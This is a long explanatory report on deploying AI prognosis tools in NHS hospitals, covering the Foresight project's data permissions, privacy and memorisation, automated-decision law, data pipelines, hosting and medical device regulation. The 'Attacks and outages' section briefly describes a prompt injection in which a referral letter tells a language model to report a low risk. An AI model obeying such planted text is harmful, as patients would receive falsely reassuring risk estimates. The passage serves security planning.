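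It is unclear whether Foresight counted as COVID-19 research. Its researchers said that they were predicting the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic, and the indirect effects do reach almost every part of medicine, but Ellershaw's slides describe testing the model on the risk of about 1,500 diseases. The best guide to how independent reviewers would have seen this is how the advisory group treated eight other projects under the same agreement. On 12 June it declined to support four of them (medConfidential wrongly called this a majority), mostly because COVID-19 was not central enough. One of the four was a study of unplanned hospital use in the last year of life. By October the group had accepted rewritten versions of that project and one other. It never ruled on Foresight, but the project seems unlikely to have passed without similar changes.

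medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account, reports that the ICO found NHS England, not HDR UK, to be the controller and accepted that the project was about COVID-19. It also reports a finding that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

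The project is still paused. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. Before the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and run early evaluations. They had not asked to export any results, so no checked performance figures have come out of the environment. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what the launch publicity was based on. That is a fair question, although much of the publicity described what the model *could* do.

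A change in the rules may not help Foresight. The government planned a formal direction in November 2025 to open the pandemic GP data to other research, according to a MediFormatica repost, and medConfidential says that one took effect in 2026. The planned title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it covers studies whose participants have agreed to take part, which Foresight's 57 million patients never did.

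### What the team could have done differently

The easiest remedy was to submit Foresight by name to the advisory group and the GP group before training began. This might have taken a few months, since two of the rejected projects won support between June and October. The team could also have narrowed its aim to fit the permission, for example by predicting illness after a COVID-19 infection and leaving other diseases for a later application. If it wanted the wider model from the start, it needed a new agreement, perhaps one that excluded the pandemic GP data.

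It could also have had a small set of results checked and released before the launch, and left its wider ambitions out of the project description. NHS England's page listed expansion beyond COVID-19 research among the next steps, which was honest but unlikely to reassure GPs who had shared data only for the pandemic.

### Taking one person out of a trained model

An opt-out removes a patient's row from a table, but not that record's effect on a model already trained on it. Each record slightly changes millions of parameters, and nobody can identify which part of those changes came from one person. The only sure way to remove the effect is to delete the record and retrain the model. Faster "unlearning" methods exist, but it is hard to prove that they have worked.

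Retraining a model like Foresight without a patient's records removes their data, so ZME Science went too far in calling removal impossible. Foresight England had 243 million parameters and took four days to train on eight graphics chips, so the team could have retrained it, though not every time somebody opted out. Retraining also requires the original data, and the advisory group warned that data used for models under the COVID agreement would not be readily available once the programme ended. The sensible arrangement is to apply new opt-outs at each planned retraining and tell patients so.

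If a trust uses an outside embedding model and trains only a logistic regression on its own patients' records, it can refit the regression in minutes without the data of a patient who objects. Removing a patient's data is hardest when a large model has been trained from scratch on patient records.

### Re-identification and memorisation

Taking names off records does not make them anonymous. *Pseudonymisation* replaces the name and NHS number with a code but keeps all of one person's events linked, and the law still treats the records as personal data for anyone who can reverse the process. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. Roughly 1,500 women give birth in England on any one day, so a neighbour with access to the data who knew one child's birthday could narrow the search to about that many. A second birthday would usually leave one woman, and a third would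 make the match almost certain. The neighbour could then read every other diagnosis under the same code. A secure environment is meant to prevent the neighbour from getting into the data.

Whether data identify someone also depends on who holds them. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) describes a Court of Appeal ruling on a cyber-attack, in which the court considered whether the controller could identify people, regardless of whether the attacker could. A trust that keeps the key to its codes should therefore protect the coded records as personal data. The advisory group raised a related problem about NHS England's planned merger with DHSC. Data that are pseudonymised when the department holds them today may not be after the merger, even if no field changes.

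A model trained on patient records can reproduce parts of them, which is called *memorisation*. This is most likely with passages that are repeated often or are very unusual. Somebody who knows the first few events in the history of a patient with a rare disease might prompt the model with them and get the rest. Luc Rocher, a data-privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, called building powerful generative models that protect patients an "open, unsolved scientific problem".

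Developers can reduce the risk that a model reveals patients' records by removing duplicates, stripping names from free text, dropping very rare codes and replacing exact dates with intervals. They can also use *differential privacy*, which limits each patient's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly the same without that patient. The noise makes the model less accurate, usually most for small groups. A tool that outputs only a risk estimate reveals much less than one that writes text. Before release, testers should try to extract training records and check whether the model treats patients in its training data differently from other patients.

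medConfidential argues that only findings should leave a secure environment, never the model. That would suit research into which treatments work, but a hospital can't calculate a patient's risk from a finding alone. For a prognosis tool, the realistic choice is between releasing a model after tests like these and running it inside a controlled system that the hospital can query.

### When a risk score counts as a decision

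On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

The UK's looser rules on automated decisions do little to help hospitals. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) points out that they do not cover special category data, which includes health data. Under Article 22B, a trust may not use health data to make a significant decision by automated means alone unless the patient has explicitly consented or the decision meets a narrow legal test involving substantial public interest. Even then, the patient must be able to learn about the decision,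 comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

The relevant parts of the Act are in force. The regulations that brought section 80 into force did the same for the changes on research and reuse of data, according to LexisNexis (2026). The new rules on complaints followed on 19 June 2026 (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026, so a trust should check that it is using the current version.

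A risk score becomes a decision when it determines what happens to the patient. This depends on whether a person had any meaningful involvement and whether the effect was legal or similarly significant. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score could itself be the decision if lenders relied on it heavily. UK courts need not follow that ruling, but it shows how a supplier's "advisory" score could be treated as a decision.

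| What follows the score | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A nurse reads the flag and the notes, then chooses whether to ring | A person decides, so the restriction does not apply |
| Software books an extra call for everyone above 15% | Automated, but probably not significant if usual care is unchanged |
| A manager approves 200 cases without opening them | Probably automated, because the involvement is not meaningful |
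| Software refuses home care to anyone below a threshold | Automated and significant, so normally unlawful |

In the earlier hypothetical week of discharges, nobody would look at the 760 people without a flag, 40 of whom came back to hospital. If the service on offer is important enough, leaving those people out is a significant decision made without a human. A trust can deal with this by letting staff refer unflagged patients and having someone review a sample of them.

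### Documents to have before any data moves

| Document | What it must settle |
|---|---|
| Purpose statement or research protocol | Whether the work is care, service planning or research, and which later uses it excludes |
| List of data fields and dates | Why the project needs each one, and any limits attached to the source |
| Record of legal bases | The Article 6 basis and the Article 9 condition, with separate entries for training and for live use |
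| Confidentiality evidence | Consent wording, section 251 approval, legal direction or proof of anonymisation |
| Ethics approval, or a written reason for not needing it | That it matches the stated purpose |
| Completed DPIA | Risks, remedies and the data protection officer's advice |
| Opt-out plan | Which opt-outs apply, who applies them and when they reach the model |
| Controller and processor agreements | Who decides, who only follows instructions, and whether a supplier may reuse the data |
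| Data sharing agreement and secure environment approval | Who gets in, what may leave, and whether that includes the model |
| Review by the bodies that supplied the data | Their view of this project, by name |
| Privacy notice | What patients can read about the use and how they can object |
| Re-identification and memorisation test plan | Who will attack the model, and what result would block its release |
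| Note on automated decisions | What follows a score, who can change it and who looks at unflagged patients |
| End-of-project plan | What happens to the data and the model, and whether retraining will still be possible |

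## Preparing the data and the computing

Once a trust has permission to use its records, it has to get the right ones to the model and return a result in time for someone to act on it. For example, an 81-year-old woman is admitted with pneumonia on Tuesday and is due to go home on Friday. Staff enter her details, and software extracts them, links them to her earlier records and converts them into the model's input. The model then calculates a risk, which appears on a nurse's screen. A fault at any of these steps will often produce a believable number instead of an error message, so the people running the tool need to know how to recognise each fault.

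### From the ward to the screen

Much of the trouble starts at data entry. Diagnosis codes for a hospital stay arrive late, because clinical coders in England assign them from the notes after the patient has left, sometimes weeks later. On Friday the woman's pneumonia is recorded only in the text of her notes. Old records, however, contain complete codes for every stay, including those entered after the patient went home, so a model trained on them will do very well on past records and noticeably worse in live use. To prevent this, developers have to rebuild each training record as it stood at the moment of prediction, so they need to know when staff entered each item as well as the date it refers to. Some information never reaches a computer. A digital lead quoted in The King's Fund's *Infrastructure for innovation*, a long read from 2025, said that when all the ward's devices are in use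 it is easier to take a paper fluid chart out of the drawer.

Next, software copies the woman's record out of the hospital's system, either when a doctor signs the discharge note or in a nightly batch. A copy made at 2am will miss a fall later that morning. Free text goes missing more easily than codes, because it may sit in a separate system or the extract may leave it out to protect privacy. Many models will still return a risk score for an empty note. Missing notes usually show up as a group of patients with almost identical scores, but counting the notes that arrive from each ward every day will catch the problem sooner.

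To find her earlier admissions, the software uses her NHS number, the ten-digit number that identifies each patient in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland use their own numbers. The NHS number's last digit is a check on the other nine, which catches most typing errors but not a valid number entered for the wrong person. If the hospital holds two records for her, perhaps because she once arrived by ambulance without identification, the model may get only the newer one, and a woman with four admissions last year will appear to have had none. If two people's records are merged, the model may count one person's admissions as the other's. Staff may spot duplicate records from a rise in patients with no history, or from the same name and date of birth appearing twice with different risks.

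Waiting lists also contain duplicate entries. One NHS tool flags outpatient entries that may no longer belong on the list, for example because the patient has died or appears twice. Trusts using it had asked to remove 218,389 patients by the end of March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026), though that total covers every reason for removal, not just duplication.

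The software then converts the record into the model's input format. It replaces codes with descriptions, puts entries in date order and cuts off any text that exceeds the model's limit. Cutting text can make the model much less accurate. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked language models questions about hospital records. One model, which could take in only 8,192 tokens, answered 92.6% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 6.2% on the longest. People with the longest records are often the sickest, and a prognosis tool that cut their records would estimate their risks from only part of each record.

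A changed template is harder to spot. If the hospital adds the heading "Palliative care needs" to every discharge note, a model that has learned to associate the phrase with dying patients may raise everybody's predicted risk. The average predicted risk will then jump on a particular day, probably on the wards that switched first, although the patients are much the same as the week before.

A run can fail outright, which is easy to see, or it can return an incomplete result. Gögl and Yau found that, on very long pathology reports, their model occasionally left the survival probability out of its written assessment, so they used the figure from the separate survival layer instead. A trust also needs a rule for replacing missing values. The replacement must never be a zero, or a blank that sorts to the bottom of the list, because staff will read either one as low risk.

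Finally, the risk score has to appear in the right patient's record, with the time it was calculated. Without that time, a score from Wednesday looks current on Friday. If a patient changes wards on Thursday, her score may be on a list that nobody in her new ward opens.

### What the NHS already has

Most English hospitals now keep electronic health records, which the NHS usually calls electronic patient records. NHS England announced in November 2023 that 90% of trusts had a system for them. That figure is three years old and doesn't show how much of each patient's care the systems hold. Social care is further behind. Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* notes that many care providers have only recently adopted digital records.

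Two common standards help data to move between these systems. One is SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary that Foresight's developers used. The other, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), sets out how to package information for exchange. A blood test result sent using FHIR has labelled fields for the patient, test, value, unit and time. FHIR also has a format for risk assessments, which a prognosis tool can use to return its result. But two hospitals can both follow FHIR and still record "lives alone" in different places, or only in free text. In a summary of its views, *Four questions for the single patient record* (2026), the Health Foundation, a charity, says that voluntary and standards-based approaches to sharing data have "repeatedly fallen short".

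Shared care records let clinicians see information from other services in their region, but they are not connected nationally. The Summary Care Record, the one national record for direct care, covers key facts such as medicines and allergies, and patients can opt out. Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record* describes the record's contents as limited. A hospital in Leeds could not rely on either type of record to learn that the woman spent a week in a Bristol hospital last spring.

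The Federated Data Platform connects data that NHS organisations hold in different places and formats. NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by the American company Palantir, according to Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026). At the end of May 2026, NHS England counted 139 trusts live on the platform, 170 signed up and 35 integrated care boards using it. About two-thirds of trusts were therefore live, based on the total of 205 in a minister's answer from February (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Trusts*, 2026). The platform covers few mental health and community services. Another ministerial answer listed 96 acute trusts in January but only nine mental health trusts and one community trust (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026).

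OPTICA, a product on the NHS federated data platform, already gathers the information needed to plan discharges, which is much of what a readmission tool would use. NHS England credits it with cutting delays by about 14% for patients who stay more than a week. The figure compares the year before each trust adopted OPTICA with the year after, so other changes could explain the fall. According to Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026), the BMJ has criticised similar claims for the whole platform and reported internal data showing no meaningful difference between trusts that had adopted the platform and those that had not.

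The same article reported a leaked memo of 31 March in which Ming Tang, NHS England's interim digital chief, planned to give every trust and care board on the platform access to language models for local development. A trust could then build a prognosis tool next to its own data. But the supplier will change. Ministers announced on 16 November that Palantir's contract will end in March 2029, according to *WIN* (2026) by Good Law Project, which campaigned against the company. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new tender starts in late 2027. A tool built on the platform today may have to move in little more than two years, so the trust should keep its own copy of the model, the conversion code and the test data.

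The single patient record is still a plan, and the Health Bill would give ministers the power to create it through regulations. In its fact sheet of May 2026, the government promised to connect existing shared care records to give better access to records for at least 80% of patients by March 2027. All patients should have a core set of their data in the new record from 2028, and the full range by 2030. Frailty is one of the first two areas, which suits readmission tools because many of the people who return to hospital are old and frail. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, lists diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and care plans among the record's contents. Its list leaves out free-text notes, which language models read best, though the list is not exhaustive. The Bill creates no new legal route for using the record to train a model. On 1 December 2026, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The single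 patient record must have trust built into it* still called for the Bill to include open standards and usable data.

### Closed systems and old computers

A trust with a modern record system may still be unable to get its own data out. In the conversations behind *Infrastructure for innovation*, staff and suppliers said that some record-system suppliers refuse access to the data, some allow it but give no help, and some charge for it. A neurologist said that the hospital owns the data but the company owns the database. The trust can choose a supplier that already connects to its records, hire engineers to build the connection or renegotiate the contract, but each option costs money before anybody has tested a prediction.

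Basic IT is often poor as well. The King's Fund estimates that between 10% and 50% of NHS systems need modernising, a range so wide that a trust can only learn its own figure by auditing its equipment. One digital lead described computers that struggle to run Outlook and a web browser at the same time. A GP could not update a printer driver without the central IT desk logging on remotely. Because of budget cuts and high turnover, the IT worker who understood a ward's systems has often left. Organisations also tend to take money out of technology budgets after buying a tool, which leaves little for putting it into use.

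These interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and a neurosurgeon in the same piece described a department as well equipped as the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital. There is Scottish evidence of similar problems, though. In *Participatory development of innovation and implementation strategy*, Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2026) analysed a workshop held by NHS Grampian and found fragmented data among the weaknesses and reducing firewall barriers among the priorities.

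The King's Fund wants national bodies to enforce data standards and make clear that they expect software to allow access to data. Without waiting for national action, a trust that is about to renew a contract can require full data export, including free text and the time of each entry, as a condition of signing.

### How big a computer

A model's size in memory is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB at 2 bytes each, which is a common setting. Rounding the parameters so that each takes up half a byte, which is called *quantisation*, cuts this to 35 GB. The graphics chips in the Finnish study hold 80 GB each, so the full version needs two chips and the rounded one fits on one. Many of the models a trust might choose are far smaller.

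| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUTron, fine-tuned on notes | 109 million | 0.2 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Gögl and Yau's survival model | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| Hegselmann and colleagues' embedding model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Large open general model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

These figures leave out working memory, which holds the model's intermediate results and grows with the length of the record. In the Finnish tests, a 70-billion-parameter model took up to 148 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and up to 54 GB at half a byte. Memory use also depends on the software. A 20-billion-parameter model, whose weights should need about 40 GB, ran out of memory on the 160 GB machine. A trust should therefore test its longest real records on the hardware it plans to use before buying it.

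Processing time is the other limit. Scoring 800 inpatients a day at 20,000 tokens each (about 15,000 English words) means processing 16 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, this takes about 2.2 hours, so a run that starts at 5am finishes at about 7:15am, before most ward rounds.

The speed in that calculation is an assumption, and actual speeds vary a lot between models. In Finland, the slowest answer from the best 70-billion-parameter model took 19.7 seconds, and the slowest from a 30-billion-parameter model took 8.9. If those answers were for the longest records, which ran to nearly 27,000 tokens, the models read about 1,360 and 3,000 tokens a second. Processing the 800 patients' records would then take 3.3 hours or 1.5 hours. Models that write out their reasoning first are slower still, taking up to 153 seconds for one answer. The trust needs enough spare capacity to repeat a failed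 run before staff start making discharge decisions.

### What happened when a Finnish team did this

Saukkoriipi and colleagues ran their models offline, on pseudonymised hospital records that never left a secure system. They tested the models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer, such as which breast a tumour was in or whether it had spread. An oncologist had already answered them. The study tested fact-finding and not prediction, but a prognosis tool that pulls facts out of notes needs the same ability.

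The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the right answer 95.3% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-30B scored 95.1% using less than half the memory. Models specially trained on medical text or Finnish did no better than general ones, so a trust shouldn't pay extra for a "medical" label without running its own test.

The oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers from the best model that the automatic marking had rejected. Of these, 15 were right, 15 contained harmless errors, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) contained errors that could have affected the patient's care. In 16 cases, one wording of a question produced the right answer and the other produced a clinically significant error. With an error rate of 2.9% per question, a tool that extracted ten facts per patient would make at least one such error for about a quarter of patients, if the errors were independent. A model that learns risks directly from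 the notes avoids this particular problem because it has no separate step that must get each fact right.

The effect of quantisation on accuracy varied by model. At half a byte per parameter, Qwen3-30B lost only one percentage point and Llama-3.1-70B lost three, but the closely related Llama-3.3-70B fell from 94.9% to 84.6%. Llama-3.1-70B dropped to 65.1% at a whole byte per parameter, which should reduce accuracy less. A supplier's accuracy figures for the full model are therefore a poor guide to the compressed version a hospital runs. Calibration also differed between the same two Llama models, which had nearly equal accuracy but calibration errors of 12 and 4 percentage points.

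The test conditions were easier than those on a live ward. The records held only material relevant to breast cancer, the prompts listed the possible answers, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of questions that the oncologist had answered differently two months apart. Errors could well be more frequent on a general medical ward, where the notes are messier and there is no list of answers.

### Where to run the model

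A trust can run the model on its own machines, rent computing power in a cloud that the NHS controls, or send each record through an interface to a model that a supplier runs.

| | On site | NHS-controlled cloud | Supplier's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Records stay on the trust's network, and the trust has to secure the machine | Records leave the building but stay under NHS contracts, which must limit what the cloud company's staff can see | Every prediction sends a record to the supplier, so the contract must cover storage and reuse |
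| Cost | High at the start, then mainly power and staff | Rental by the hour, with no building work | Payment for each token, with little to buy |
| Control over versions | The trust keeps the exact model file | The same, if the trust loads its own model | The supplier decides when to change or retire a model |
| Staff needed | Engineers for the hardware, the model and the data connection | Engineers for the model and the data connection | Engineers for the data connection, and someone to manage the contract |

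Paying by the token can be cheap. At an illustrative price of £1 per million tokens, 16 million tokens a day would cost £16, or less than £6,000 a year. Two data-centre graphics chips and a server cost much more than that, and this workload would keep them busy for only about two hours a day. On-site machines make financial sense only if other projects share them, or if the model is small enough to run on modest equipment.

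Government policy since 2013 has told public bodies to consider the cloud first, but the NHS still uses both the cloud and its own servers. Older hospital data centres may lack the space, cooling or electricity for AI hardware. The King's Fund nevertheless found that many of the trusts leading on AI are buying their own servers, because they consider the cloud expensive, particularly for large sets of scans. Text takes up far less storage than scans, so cost is a weaker objection to using the cloud for a text-based readmission tool.

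NHS control does not settle every question about privacy either. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, has asked NHS England how Palantir's staff gained access to patient data on the Federated Data Platform, according to Digital Health News.

The best argument for the NHS running the model itself is control over versions. The Finnish team recorded the exact version of every model and turned off random variation, so the same record always gave the same answer. With a supplier's interface, a change of model can suddenly alter the predicted risks, so the contract should require notice and a period when the old and new versions run together.

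An NHS-controlled cloud or a modest on-site machine seems sensible for a small model fine-tuned on discharge notes. A supplier's interface suits a trust that wants to try a large general model on a few hundred test records, if the trust's data protection agreements allow it.

### Attacks and outages

A prognosis tool adds another copy of patients' records, another set of logins and often another company, and each gives an attacker a way in. The model's server needs no open connection to the internet. The account that reads the records should not be able to change them, and the tool needs only one narrow permission to write its result back. With a language model, someone could also add text to a referral letter telling the model to report a low risk, and a prompted model might follow the instruction. Models that only turn text into a number can't follow instructions, although odd text can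 still shift their output.

Cyberattacks on the NHS have been serious enough to justify planning for weeks without a system. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted at least 80 trusts in England. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, including King's College Hospital, one of the sites whose records trained the first Foresight model. The hospitals' own record systems kept working, but far fewer test results came through for weeks. A prognosis tool would have kept calculating risks from records that lacked recent blood tests. Such a tool needs a list of minimum inputs, and should show no score when any of them is missing.

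During an outage, the screen should show "not available" and the time of the last successful run. The ward can then use LACE to choose whom to ring, because a nurse can add up its four items on paper. Hospitals should make sure staff remember how to use this older score so that they can fall back on it when the new tool fails.

After an outage, staff type up their paper notes, so hundreds of entries have the wrong time and the records fill in over several days. Scores from that period may look normal even though they are based on incomplete records. It is safer to withhold scores until the number of notes and test results returns to its usual level, and then to rescore every current patient.

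## Meeting medical device law and national evidence standards

Software that estimates a patient's risk can legally be a medical device. Before selling it to a hospital, the manufacturer must write down what the product is for and check whether that purpose makes it a device. If it does, the manufacturer must find its risk class and then register it or obtain certification. NICE advises separately on whether the tool is worth buying.

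The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices in England, Scotland and Wales. Ministers have amended them many times, including a change in force since June 2025 that tightened the rules on monitoring devices already in use. The risk classes come from a 1993 EU directive, written before regulators had to classify software that could read a discharge note.

### Writing the intended purpose

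The *intended purpose* is the manufacturer's statement of what a product is for. In law it includes the labelling, instructions and promotional material, so a claim on a website counts as much as one in the manual. The best current guide to how the regulator interprets such claims is the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026). It covers tools that record a consultation and write it up, often with a language model, and most of its reasoning also applies to tools that read notes. It sets out the MHRA's view of the law but is not itself law.

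For the readmission tool, a usable statement might be: "This tool estimates the chance that an adult leaving a general medical ward at this hospital will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days, using the signed discharge note. Discharge nurses use the estimate, together with the patient's record, to choose which patients to phone. It is not for deciding whether a patient goes home or whether to limit treatment."

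Each phrase limits what the manufacturer has to prove. Without "unplanned", the tool could fill the call list with people the hospital already expects back, as NYUTron tended to do. If the manufacturer added maternity wards, it would need evidence from maternity wards.

The last sentence helps only if the rest of the product is consistent with it. The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer, such as "this product is not for diagnosis", when a sales presentation implies the opposite. It also expects manufacturers to reduce foreseeable misuse through design before they rely on warnings. If the score is not meant to influence the decision to discharge, the software could hide it until the doctor has signed the discharge note, which will be more effective than a written warning.

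### Deciding whether the product is a device

The Regulations define a medical device as an instrument, software or other article intended for purposes that include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. "Prognosis" and "prediction" are not on that list, but the MHRA uses both words in its worked examples of why a product is or is not a device. A trust would be unwise to rely on the argument, which a supplier could make from the wording alone, that a pure forecast falls outside the law. That argument is weak wherever staff use the forecast to choose treatment, because treatment is on the list.

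The MHRA does not count a notes summariser as a medical device if it only condenses what staff have said or recorded and a clinician checks the draft. One of its examples is a tool that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record. A summariser becomes a device if it offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or follow-up, or if the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the software itself has not changed. Adding "high risk of readmission" to a summary also makes the tool a device, because nobody wrote that in the notes.

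A tool might predict that a ward will need 24 beds on Thursday. Nobody treats a patient differently because of that number, so the tool has no medical purpose, and the MHRA is clear that use in a hospital does not by itself make software a device. But many such forecasts add up each patient's chance of still being on the ward. If a later version shows staff that one woman has an 80% chance of a long stay, and they start planning her care around it, the manufacturer has to reassess the product.

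A tool that estimates an individual patient's risk of death is a medical device because it produces new information about that patient, which doctors might use to choose between more chemotherapy and palliative care. The MHRA looks at a tool's purpose rather than its technology, so a logistic regression sold for the same use would also be a device.

The readmission flag is harder to classify. The safer assumption is that it is a device, because it sorts a list of phone calls that nurses make to catch complications early, which is prevention. A supplier may call it administrative because it only sorts the list. The MHRA answers enquiries about products whose status is unclear, and a trust should see its reply before signing a contract.

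Doctors' organisations object to how the MHRA decides which voice tools count as medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) said that similar products may face different rules depending on their marketing, and that a summary which shapes treatment is effectively decision support. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported complaints that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, had already said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had all asked which tools were regulated, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). The MHRA also says that it considers what a product actually does and what a reasonable user would expect of it.

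The RCP has a point about summaries, particularly since the MHRA's reasoning relies on a clinician checking the draft. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that this kind of check can become superficial when the system has in practice already made the decision. The objection has less force for prognosis tools, because a tool that shows a 40% risk of death is plainly doing more than taking notes, however its supplier describes it.

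### Finding the class and getting certified

Devices fall into four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Two classification rules matter most for software. Rule 10 puts devices that "allow direct diagnosis" in Class IIa, or in IIb if they monitor vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. Rule 12 puts every other powered device, including software, in Class I.

The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" to include software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. In its example, a tool belongs in Class IIa if it calculates the probability that a patient has a disease and staff are meant to rely on the result when choosing treatment.

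Class IIa is the safer assumption for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. A supplier might claim Class I because this risk differs from the probability of having a disease now, but the MHRA's definition of diagnostic software also covers information for treating illness. A doctor who decides against chemotherapy because of a 70% risk of death relies on that number as heavily as one who acts on a 70% probability of cancer. Class I is arguable for a flag that only sets the order of phone calls.

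A device's class determines who checks it. A Class I manufacturer declares that its own device meets the Regulations and registers it with the MHRA, and no outside body reviews the evidence first. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from an *approved body*, an organisation authorised to inspect manufacturers and their evidence. The manufacturer can then apply the UKCA mark, the British sign of conformity. Great Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark, for which a *notified body* has the same role.

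A trust should ask for the certificate and compare its wording with the planned use, because a certificate for predicting death from lung cancer does not cover frailty. It should not leave this check to individual doctors. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on AI scribes in general practice, described a lack of support for clinicians trying to verify a product's regulatory status. For a Class I product, an entry in the MHRA's register is weak reassurance because it shows only that the manufacturer has registered.

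### Tools built by a trust, and general chatbots

A trust that fine-tunes a model on its own notes has no supplier to take these steps. The MHRA has long held that a hospital making a device for its own patients is not placing it on the market, so the tool needs no UKCA mark. But each trust is a separate legal body, and a trust that passes its tool to another, even for free, becomes a manufacturer with all the usual duties. An integrated care board that wants all its hospitals to use one in-house tool will probably need to get it certified.

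Under this exemption nobody outside the trust has to check the tool, so the trust should prepare the documents an approved body would have asked for, including the intended purpose, a risk analysis, the test results and a version history. It will need most of these for its clinical safety case anyway.

When a doctor pastes a record into a general chatbot and asks how long the patient has to live, the chatbot stays outside device law. Its maker has not sold it for prognosis, and the MHRA says that misuse by a user does not inherently give a product a new intended purpose. The doctor is therefore relying on a tool that nobody has certified for the task, and may also have sent the patient's record to a company with no right to it.

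If the trust writes a standard prompt, connects the chatbot to its records and displays the answer on ward screens as a risk of death, it has decided what the product is for and has probably made an in-house device. A company selling the same system would be its manufacturer, even if another firm trained the model. The MHRA also expects manufacturers of generative products to keep them within their stated purpose, so the manufacturer of a note-taking tool is partly responsible if the tool readily gives a prognosis when asked.

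### Northern Ireland, the EU and the United States

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation applies in Northern Ireland instead of the British rules under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade with Northern Ireland. The regulation's definition of a device explicitly includes prediction and prognosis, so the argument about those words being missing from the British definition does not arise there.

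The EU's classes are also stricter. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Hospitals may still build their own devices, but among other conditions, they must show that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

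| Product | England, Scotland and Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser of notes | Not a device if it adds nothing new and makes no medical claims | Probably the same |
| Forecast of a ward's bed use | Not a device | Not a device |
| Readmission flag for follow-up calls | Probably a device, Class I or IIa | Probably a device, Class IIa or higher |
| One patient's risk of death | Device, most likely Class IIa | Device, Class IIa, IIb or III |
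| The same tool, built by a hospital for its own patients | No UKCA mark needed | No CE mark needed if the hospital meets the conditions |

A supplier with a Class I registration in Great Britain may be unable to sell the same product in Northern Ireland. In the EU itself, the AI Act will add duties for AI devices that need outside certification, from August 2027 at the earliest.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports a doctor's decision, as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A model that turns a long set of notes into a single percentage would be unlikely to meet that condition. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is also building a new framework for AI in medical software. At a Boston conference in October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's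 *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert advisory body with no legal powers, to recommend a new framework to replace rules that date from 1993. Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist, chaired it, and its deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

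The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Alongside polling and workshops with the public, it ran a call for evidence from December 2025 to February 2026, which drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. This suggests that many of the people who work with the rules find them inadequate, but it is not a measure of public opinion, because people who answer a call for evidence usually have a stake in the outcome.

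The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, grouped under regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. It also wants manufacturers and hospitals to share responsibility under clear contracts, regulators to monitor devices throughout their use, and health departments to provide a toolbox for judging readiness.

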